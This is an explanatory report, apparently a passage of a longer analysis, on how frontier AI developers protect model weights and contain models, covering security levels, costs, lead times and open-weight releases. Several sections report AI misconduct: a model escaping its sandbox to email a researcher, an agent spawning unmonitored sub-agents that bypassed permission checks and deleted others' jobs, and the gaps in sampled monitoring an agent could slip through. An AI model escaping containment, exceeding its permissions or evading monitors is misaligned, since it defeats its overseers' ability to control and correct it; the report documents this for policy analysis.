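These pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race, so they are stronger evidence than any policy document that it will give up time for security. They are weaker evidence of its lasting level of security, because a pause protects a model only while it continues, and outsiders can't check the details that determine how much the new security standard is worth. The Financial Times' sources still put the company at or just below SL3 in December.

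### What made the companies act

A company can tighten security before its models reach a dangerous level, once they have reached it, or only after something goes wrong. The full defence of light security depends on companies acting at one of the first two points. The table classifies the main security steps by this timing.

| Step | What it mainly protected | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits access to new research, summer 2024 | Research secrets | No known threshold or incident |
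| OpenAI speeds up its security work, early 2025 | Research secrets and weights | Suspected copying by DeepSeek, according to insiders; OpenAI denied that there was a specific cause |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Weights | A capability threshold |
| Anthropic's company-wide effort, April 2026 | Weights and customer data | A much more capable model, though no formal threshold |
| OpenAI restricts hacking tests, July 2026 | Containment | An incident |
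| Anthropic hardens its test environments, July and August 2026 | Containment | An incident |
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra, August 2026 | Weights and containment | A threshold it might have reached, soon after an incident |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Containment | An incident |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Security and other safety work | No security incident, according to Amodei |

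Some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic calls the April effort proactive and cites capability and the growth of its systems as its reasons. But Constantin mentions that an Anthropic model had once escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher, which may also have influenced the company. OpenAI's pause over Astra is even harder to classify, because the company was responding to a possible "Critical" model less than a month after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have paused without the attack.

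The companies usually improved the security of their weights and secrets without waiting for a known theft, but they tightened containment mostly after a model had got out.

This difference is partly an illusion, because no developer has confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so any improvement in weight security will appear to come before an incident. But the difference still matters for the future. Containment failures leave visible damage, and in 2026 they made both companies act within weeks. A company that learns from such accidents can do reasonably well as long as they stay small, but it can't learn from a theft it never discovers. Weight security therefore depends much more on foresight and on a company's willingness to spend money defending against a threat it may never detect.

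Formal thresholds explain little of the record so far. Only the activation of ASL-3 clearly followed from one. Anthropic says that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", but its example is the filters that block dangerous requests, not protection against theft. The company's largest known security effort came in response to a model capable of hacking, even though its policy has no threshold for hacking.

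There is some evidence that Anthropic protects stronger models better than weaker ones. According to its first risk report, in February 2026 the company kept Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, which includes controls against the theft of weights, and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less extensive ASL-2. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, so this difference fits what supporters of proportional security describe. But Anthropic had no standard above ASL-3 in use for the models that followed. Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 also got ASL-3, although they were far more capable than Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had first activated it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered this inadequate, since it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2.

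### The attackers Anthropic doesn't claim to stop

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains the most detailed public account of any leading company's defences against theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, summarises the report's appendix on these defences. They cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the last two.

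The appendix lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights. The company limits how fast data can leave its systems, allows only approved programs to run on them, and requires users of powerful cloud accounts to verify their identity every hour. Staff log in with physical security keys, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Other controls include dividing the network into separate parts and monitoring it centrally for unusual behaviour.

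Some of these measures are demanding. RAND's benchmark doesn't require a hardware limit on outgoing data until SL4, although Anthropic's version may not be as strict. But a company's level depends on its weakest point, and the published report doesn't show where that is. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. This is sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell a strong control from one with a large exception.

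Anthropic also expects protection to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. Models help attackers faster than companies can improve their defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The last reason is that better safeguards can make theft more likely, a drawback that companies rarely mention in their plans. A criminal who can get what he wants by tricking a chatbot has no need to break into a data centre. Once the safeguards are good enough to stop him, stealing the model may be his easiest remaining option. A company that improves its safeguards should therefore raise its security at the same time, even if its models stay the same.

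### Protections that were missing in practice

The August report also describes several cases in which an existing protection didn't cover everyone it should have. Most were failures of safeguards or access control, and none were thefts of weights, but they show how reliably a leading company applies its own rules.

The largest lapse was in Anthropic's biological filters, which for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but by Anthropic's account many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a person with basic training who wanted to make a known weapon. Constantin explains that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic therefore had to search the original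 conversations to find out what had happened.

The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from people whose job was to test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reassuringly, this large gap seems to have done no harm. But it began with the first models that were supposed to have these filters, so Anthropic had never fully applied the protection it described. Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

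In April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw in one of these platforms to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. They had access to it for about two weeks, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of the problem, but found out only through an outsider's tip. The contractors got no weights or customer data.

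In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an unmonitored agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. If it had quietly copied something instead, there would have been no such damage to alert the company. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this because there is no record to check.

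Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this. But in August it still wasn't monitoring all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

### How much internal use Anthropic monitors

Where Anthropic monitors its staff's use of models, it often checks only a sample. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks all the reasoning that models produce in the most common agent programs. A more thorough monitor, which also includes the requests, covers 25 per cent of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02 per cent of everything else.

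A rate of 0.2 per cent means that the monitor checks one exchange in 500. If an agent needed 100 exchanges to do something harmful, a monitor that picked exchanges at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. The agent would need almost 350 exchanges before that chance reached 50 per cent. ai.rud.is reports that the hacking incidents which led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at this rate.

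The monitoring can also miss problems in the exchanges it sees. Researchers can read only about 50 cases a week, so a second stage filters the alarms. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the genuine ones. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to the report, there are also simple ways to switch the monitoring off, but the public version omits the details.

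Partial monitoring is still much better than none. It can catch a model that misbehaves often, because each instance is another chance to detect it. It is poorly suited to catching a rare but serious act, such as a single attempt to steal the weights. Anthropic expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of agents in August, so coverage is probably better now than in these figures.

We know all this because Anthropic chose to publish it. thezvi thought the company made mistakes no more often than he would have expected, and praised it for disclosing them. No other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to Constantin, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. OpenAI or Google may have had similar lapses and not disclosed them, or not noticed them.

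### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2025, no company had publicly confirmed that someone had broken in and stolen the weights of a frontier model. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, but Meta had already shared them with researchers.

Thieves have taken other things. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who walked out with more than 500 documents on chip design, at a company that most people consider a leader in security. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing information, passwords and similar credentials, and "datasets and other AI-related data", but doesn't mention weights. In the second break-in, they reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside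 cloud provider. The case shows that ordinary criminals are interested in such companies and will use a supplier as a way in. It reveals little about security at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Fireworks isn't a frontier developer.

The lack of a confirmed theft is the best argument that security has been good enough so far. Its strength depends on whether the public would have heard about a theft if one had happened.

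Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and an 80 per cent chance that such a theft would become public. If they hear of no theft, their estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. But if a theft had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, their estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is more realistic for states, since most of the well-resourced state attacks known to RAND's experts had never become public.

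Criminals are easier to notice. They usually want money, so they have to sell what they steal or threaten to publish it, and a published model can't be hidden. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has spread a leading model widely. It also fits the estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic are near SL3, the level at which a company can probably stop such groups.

Anthropic's record of noticing other problems is a further reason to doubt its security against states. It learned of the contractors' access from a tip, of the unmonitored agents from the damage they did, and of its models' intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest of those intrusions went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own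 systems would ever have caught them.

Anthropic could fairly reply that it guards the weights much more closely than it watched those tests. A thief would have to get past two-person approval, then move terabytes of data through a bandwidth-limited connection while a central system monitors for unusual behaviour. An outside criminal would probably set off an alarm, but a state with someone inside the company might know how to avoid that, and Anthropic doesn't claim it could stop such an attack.

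## Can security be raised in time, and who bears the cost?

A company can disconnect a test environment from the internet in an afternoon, but it can't build a guarded data centre or design a new chip that quickly. Waiting to tighten security until its models are dangerous will work only if the company has already started on the slowest measures, so someone must pay for those measures years before the danger is obvious.

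### What takes days and what takes years

Companies can take some security measures quickly, as events in 2026 showed. Anthropic cut off contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, and most of its company-wide security effort took about three months.

Reaching a whole security level takes longer. RAND (2024) listed the most urgent measures for AI companies, such as gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. It judged that a company could complete most of them in about a year if it prioritized them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides SL3 into 262 controls, which a company could introduce in steps over six to 12 months.

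SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, is a much larger project. In 2024 RAND thought that developing and installing the defences might take five years, partly because some of them did not exist yet. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND work, later called for a faster, government-led programme lasting two to three years in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

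| Time needed | What a company can do in that time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Revoke access, stop a test, disconnect a system | Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 |
| A few months | Block outgoing traffic by default, remove unnecessary access | Anthropic's effort from April 2026 |
| Six to 12 months | Introduce the controls for SL3 | RAND's 2026 plan |
| Two to five years | Build secure facilities, obtain new chips, vet a workforce, reach SL5 | RAND in 2024; Nevo |

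The estimates for SL5 are guesses about something nobody has built. They also come from a small group of people who rely on one another's work, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

### Building for the strongest attackers

In March 2025 a group of security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for SL5. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, though no leading company has promised to reach SL5. The draft covers only the measures that companies must plan years ahead.

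A company can't convert an ordinary data centre to the SL5 standard on short notice. SL5 requires buildings like those where governments handle their most sensitive secrets, with unbroken walls, almost no windows, shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. At least two fully vetted people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

Chip security also has to be planned early. An ordinary computer decrypts a file before working on it, so an intruder who controls the computer can read the file. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and encrypt anything that leaves it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer part of this protection, but they rely on the computer's main processor for some of it, and commercial chip makers don't claim to stop physical attacks. Engineers have to add the missing features before a design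 goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them once the chip is on sale must wait for a later generation.

Preparing the workforce also takes time. The draft sorts staff into five levels by how close they get to the weights, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each successive level. Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks can ever be good enough for SL5.

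Together these measures would support a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would sit in even more isolated "enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and there would be a physical limit on how fast data could leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days of uninterrupted transfer to get them all out.

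The same limit would obstruct the company's own work. Developers who train one model across several distant data centres constantly send large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, they would have to move most of it on encrypted drives, which might make such training impossible. Selling access to the model is even harder to reconcile with SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, so a company that wanted real SL5 protection for its best model might have to keep it off the market.

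Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as companies come to earn more from using their models for research than from selling access to them. Their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, a point OpenAI has said it expects to reach by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably arrive after that point without a change of course. Even if the Task Force meets its own target, SL5 may come too late for the models the Task Force most wants to protect.

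One requirement also depends on a scientific advance. A company has to bring outside data into the isolated network to train its models, and a skilled attacker can hide malicious content in that data. Nobody can yet detect such content reliably.

The Task Force wants companies to build the slow parts of SL5 now, without yet working under SL5 conditions, so that they can switch within six months of deciding to. This would answer one of the main objections to early security, that it burdens research on models that are still fairly harmless. A company would pay for the buildings and chips early, but its researchers would keep their ordinary working conditions until a model needed SL5 protection. The company would still have to decide to switch in time, and by then switching would mean giving up far more convenience.

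### How early a company has to start

How quickly models progress to longer tasks gives a rough idea of how early a company has to start raising its security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the release of Mythos Preview, cites a British government assessment that abilities on test tasks now double at least every four months. METR's long-run doubling time, mostly for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, was about seven months.

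If task length doubles every *d* months and a security upgrade takes *T* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during the upgrade. Over a 24-month upgrade, it grows 64-fold if the doubling time is four months and about 11-fold if it is seven. A 24-month upgrade started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2028, the earliest date in the Task Force's target range.

To have its protection ready on time, a company must therefore set its threshold well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model needs the new protection once it can complete tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The table gives the task length at which the company must start work on the protection.

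| Length of the upgrade | Start at this task length if it doubles every 4 months | Start at this task length if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 60 months | 18 seconds | 25 minutes |

An if-then commitment can work for an upgrade that takes six or 12 months, because the company can start when a model completes 20-hour tasks. A threshold of 18-second tasks has no practical meaning for a five-year project. If a company thinks it will ever need such a defence, it has to start on a set date, whatever its present models can do.

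The upgrade time has to include the months before work starts. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed six months between tests, so a model could cross a threshold just after one test without anyone noticing until the next. Adding those six months to a 24-month upgrade lowers the starting point from 2.5 hours to 53 minutes.

A wrong forecast can also leave the company without adequate protection. Suppose it expects a doubling time of seven months and begins its 24-month upgrade when models can complete 15-hour tasks. If the real doubling time is four months, models reach the dangerous level in less than 14 months, and the company lacks adequate protection for the next ten. If progress is slower than the company expects, it finishes the upgrade early and spends some money sooner than necessary.

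Companies may have little time to reach even the lower security levels. METR's template for company policies requires SL3 before a company develops a model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks with a 50% success rate. If reaching SL3 takes 12 months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the company has to start work on SL3 when its models can complete one-hour tasks.

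These calculations rely on task length, which is an imperfect measure of danger. A model that completes tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Some dangers depend on a single difficult step, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, and a model may suddenly become able to do it without much change in its average score. Others depend on factors that task length doesn't measure, such as an attacker's laboratory skill. The tests also use tidy tasks with clear goals, and the trend could slow.

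But these objections don't give a company a reason to wait. If danger can arrive in a jump, a threshold based on average ability may give even less warning than the table suggests. The table's main lesson also holds for any measure of danger that grows steadily: the longer a defence takes to build, the more harmless models will look when the company has to start.

### Can AI speed up the work?

The same models that make attackers more capable can help a company improve its defences. If they help enough, lead times will shrink as the danger grows.

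There is good evidence that AI models can find software flaws quickly. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model found. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across about 50 partners.

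AI companies use browsers, operating systems and cloud services too, so these repairs make them safer. The partners also used the model before most attackers could. If a criminal group had stolen Mythos Preview in April, it could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, so this use of AI for defence works best if the model is secure.

Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. Nevo warned that attackers can use a new tool immediately, whereas defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others before they can change an important system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that took a week to install a repair was fairly safe in 2022, but the same delay now gives attackers enough time to exploit the flaw.

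AI also helps least with the slowest measures. It can check code and search logs, but concrete still has to set, factories have to make the chips, and investigators have to interview an employee's former colleagues. Suppose an upgrade takes eight months of software work followed by 16 months of construction. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the whole upgrade still takes almost 17 months. If the company was already doing both at once, AI saves no time.

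Capable models will therefore probably help companies reach SL3 faster, though attackers will also become more capable. The models are much less likely to let a company reach SL5 if it starts only after it sees the danger.

### What later tightening can't undo

A company that tightens its security protects only what nobody has taken yet.

How much an earlier theft of weights matters depends on what the thief wants. If task length doubles every four months, a model stolen a year ago can complete tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest model can. A commercial rival would have little use for it. Its potential for harm fades more slowly. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon will still be able to do so in three years, however much better the newest model is. The threat from hacking probably fades faster than the biological one, because defenders can use newer models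 to find and repair the flaws that an old one would exploit.

A thief can also improve a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after training are often cheap, and small teams could use them to make existing models considerably more capable. The weights may also reveal some of the methods the developer used to build them.

Still, this part of the case for light security is sound, because the theft of a truly weak model is a limited loss. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said he expected that states had already stolen models or other crucial secrets from AI companies, though he had no public proof. He also thought the models of that time were too weak for such a theft to be catastrophic. But light security is not justified for a model that is already dangerous when someone steals it, even if far stronger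 models exist a year later.

Stolen information about people can also do lasting damage. Ladish described how Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The hackers could identify some CIA officers posing as diplomats because the officers' names were missing from the records. The United States had to withdraw officers from several countries, and securing the database afterwards couldn't restore their cover.

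This case is also a warning for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to collect similar information from their staff, on a form modelled on the government's. The checks would make it harder for a spy to get a job, but a company that collects the forms before it can protect them would give foreign intelligence services a list of employees' weaknesses.

Tightening security later may also fail to remove an intruder who is already inside the network. Building a separate new network helps, because the company can start with equipment it has inspected. But it still has to move its code, data and staff across, and an attacker may have compromised any of them. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. According to Ladish, the hackers who stole plans for the F-35 fighter first entered some of the less secure companies involved in the project and then worked their way further in.

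### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods for building better models, are even harder than weights to protect if security is raised late. A company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are spread across code, documents and chat messages, and researchers can easily remember them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists through interviews and a May 2025 workshop, and identified 44 ways to obtain such insights. The specialists thought that even the weakest class of attacker could often succeed by getting information out of people. Employees may also reveal a secret in a conference talk or at a party when no one is trying to steal it. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a researcher's phone call.

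These insights are valuable because they reduce the cost of every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a developer that stole a year's lead in methods could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without them might sell the insight to someone who has them.

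Rivals may discover some insights independently within weeks, but others may give a company an advantage for years. An insight can therefore stay valuable longer than the model it was developed for. A company that doesn't protect its current models because they seem too weak may also expose the methods for building much stronger ones.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or letting each employee know only what their work requires. OpenAI's "tents" are an early version. To stop states, a company might also have to put researchers in isolated offices and restrict their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers develop ideas by talking to one another. A company can start compartmentalising at any time, but staff will still know the secrets they learned before then.

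### Why a company may spend too little

A company has good reasons to protect its models. They are among its most valuable assets, and a theft could drive away customers and damage its reputation. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) describes how opponents of regulation use such incentives to argue that the government doesn't need to force companies to protect their models, because companies already want to keep their technology from China and avoid disasters.

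Companies do respond to these incentives. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. His prediction has held up well so far, since the latest estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

Nevo gave two reasons why companies stop too early. The first is that they bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state secretly altered a model so that it would fail during a war, the developer would lose no profits in peacetime and would have little financial reason to look for the alteration. The gap between the developer's losses and the harm to others also grows over time. A stolen model stops hurting its developer's sales once the next model is out, but criminals can keep using it. A company that counts only its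 own losses when deciding how much to spend on security, as in Gordon and Loeb's economic model, will therefore spend less than the public would want.

Nevo's second reason is competition. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he called the estimate rough. If two companies had equal budgets and only one spent a third on security, the other would have 50 per cent more for everything else. Each might therefore be willing to pay for SL5 if its rival did too, but refuse to go first.

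In 2024, Nevo guessed that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. AI companies have become much richer since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. This suggests that the leading companies could raise the money if their investors wanted them to, though a valuation isn't cash.

Slower research may be the larger burden. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict employees' access. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that these steps could also slow the development of new models. Nobody knows by how much, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures they expected to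 harm productivity and collaboration. Some thought a company could limit outgoing data without much inconvenience, while others thought the limit would badly disrupt legitimate work and still fail to stop a thief.

Tighter security would also burden staff, who would work in windowless rooms, submit to monitoring and accept restrictions on their next job. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies ask staff what they could tolerate, because a plan that ignores its effect on daily work will probably fail. It also suggests starting with the most dangerous internal models and leaving the rest under lighter rules. This would reduce the burden, but companies would have to know which models are the most dangerous.

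### Government help and compulsion

Many specialists think companies can't reach SL5 without government help, even if they are willing to pay. RAND expected they would probably need assistance from national-security agencies. Ladish explained that companies can't properly test their own defences against a state. They can hire professional hackers, but these hackers are less skilled than the best state teams and can't legally bribe staff or sabotage a supplier. Employment law also limits how closely a company may investigate job applicants. In addition, someone has to stop armed intruders from stealing the drives.

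Nevo proposed that the US government fund research on secure chips and software, run test attacks on important AI systems every three months, and help build secure data centres. The government would own the data centres and run them with companies, starting with small prototypes that could also be used in an emergency to secure a model found to be dangerous after training. Taxpayers would then bear much of the cost. That is reasonable to the extent that the public would suffer most of the harm from a theft, but it would also subsidise some of the world's most valuable companies.

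Help alone doesn't solve the problem of competition, because a company may decline to use a secure facility that slows it down. A legal requirement would bind all American AI companies, so none could overtake another by skimping on security. Anne Neuberger, the former NSA official, wants the government to impose such a requirement. Arnold argues that the government should treat AI companies as strategic national assets, and that requiring them to publish their safety plans isn't enough. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, where a firm's failure can also hurt people outside it.

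An American law would not bind foreign developers, and companies could argue that strict rules help China catch up. But Chinese developers would also catch up if they could steal American models. Strict rules would help China on balance only if security slowed American companies more than theft would help their rivals, and nobody has measured either effect.

Governments also have a poor record of keeping their own secrets. Ladish noted that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and that many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which pay much more. He also worried about a government having exclusive control over such a powerful technology. He still favoured a partnership between government and industry, because he was very sceptical that market incentives would be enough, even with strong official encouragement.

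### Could better security make things worse?

A few people doubt that stronger security is desirable. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so companies would invest little and dangerous AI would arrive later, if at all. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful system could dominate the others, so everyone would race to be first. Each improvement in security moves the world closer to the second case.

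The post also raises a serious difficulty for its own argument. States can probably steal models from the leading companies already, so investors should be reluctant to fund them. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One explanation is that theft destroys less of a model's value than the argument requires, because most customers won't buy from a thief and the developer can release a better model within months. If so, better security would add little to the incentive to invest.

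Weak security can also intensify a race. A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to be more cautious, but not if it expects a rival to steal its best model. It is therefore unclear whether security speeds up or slows down AI development overall. The post leaves out misuse and acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

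## Does the release of open-weight models mean that security is loosening?

OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models, but other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, run and modify. These open-weight models keep improving, and were much stronger in 2026 than a year earlier. Critics can cite this against the prediction that security will rise with capability, which implies that developers would guard stronger models more closely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't protect them from theft or contain the model on other people's computers.

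Open-weight models also affect how much closed companies gain from security, because stealing a model gives a thief only the capabilities that free models lack.

### The strongest free models

Chinese companies published most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*) and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). American developers published more in the autumn, including Nvidia and Reflection in October (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*).

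| Published in 2026 | Model | Developer | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | About as capable overall as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | The best open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Meta | A small version of a closed model |
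| By October | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index |
| October | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Meta kept a stronger model closed |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security, in May 2025, scores 143. Two months later, the Chinese company Alibaba published a version of its Qwen3 model that scores 146. Kimi K2.6 scores 152.

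These scores are uncertain by several points. They also measure general ability, whereas Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the danger from biological weapons. Still, within a year anyone could download a model that was probably more capable overall than one Anthropic had thought needed protection from criminals.

### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, which is the time between the first closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap in scores grew only from about seven points to eight, so the longer lag is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

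For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of hacking tests.

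Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Ability | Estimate by | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
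| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones whose questions developers can't see. The gap was almost twice as large on the private tests, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public ones. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

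Even with a short lag, open-weight models can also be well behind the best closed ones in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The biggest uncertainty is whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warned that its estimate can't predict this. In July, AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest models with strong hacking ability. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview in October or November.

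### The best models are still closed

According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index on 1 September were closed, and the next four were open-weight. Anthropic gave only vetted users access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It also improved the security of its weights that year.

Meta has moved furthest toward secrecy. It published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but in April 2026 it kept its new leading model, Muse Spark, closed. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark. In October, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, it published a version of Muse Spark but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta said that the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

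OpenAI did much the same in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, but kept the weights private.

The companies with the strongest models are restricting them more, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail them by a few months in ability. Open releases limit how long the closed companies can keep an ability out of other people's hands, but they don't show that those companies are relaxing their security.

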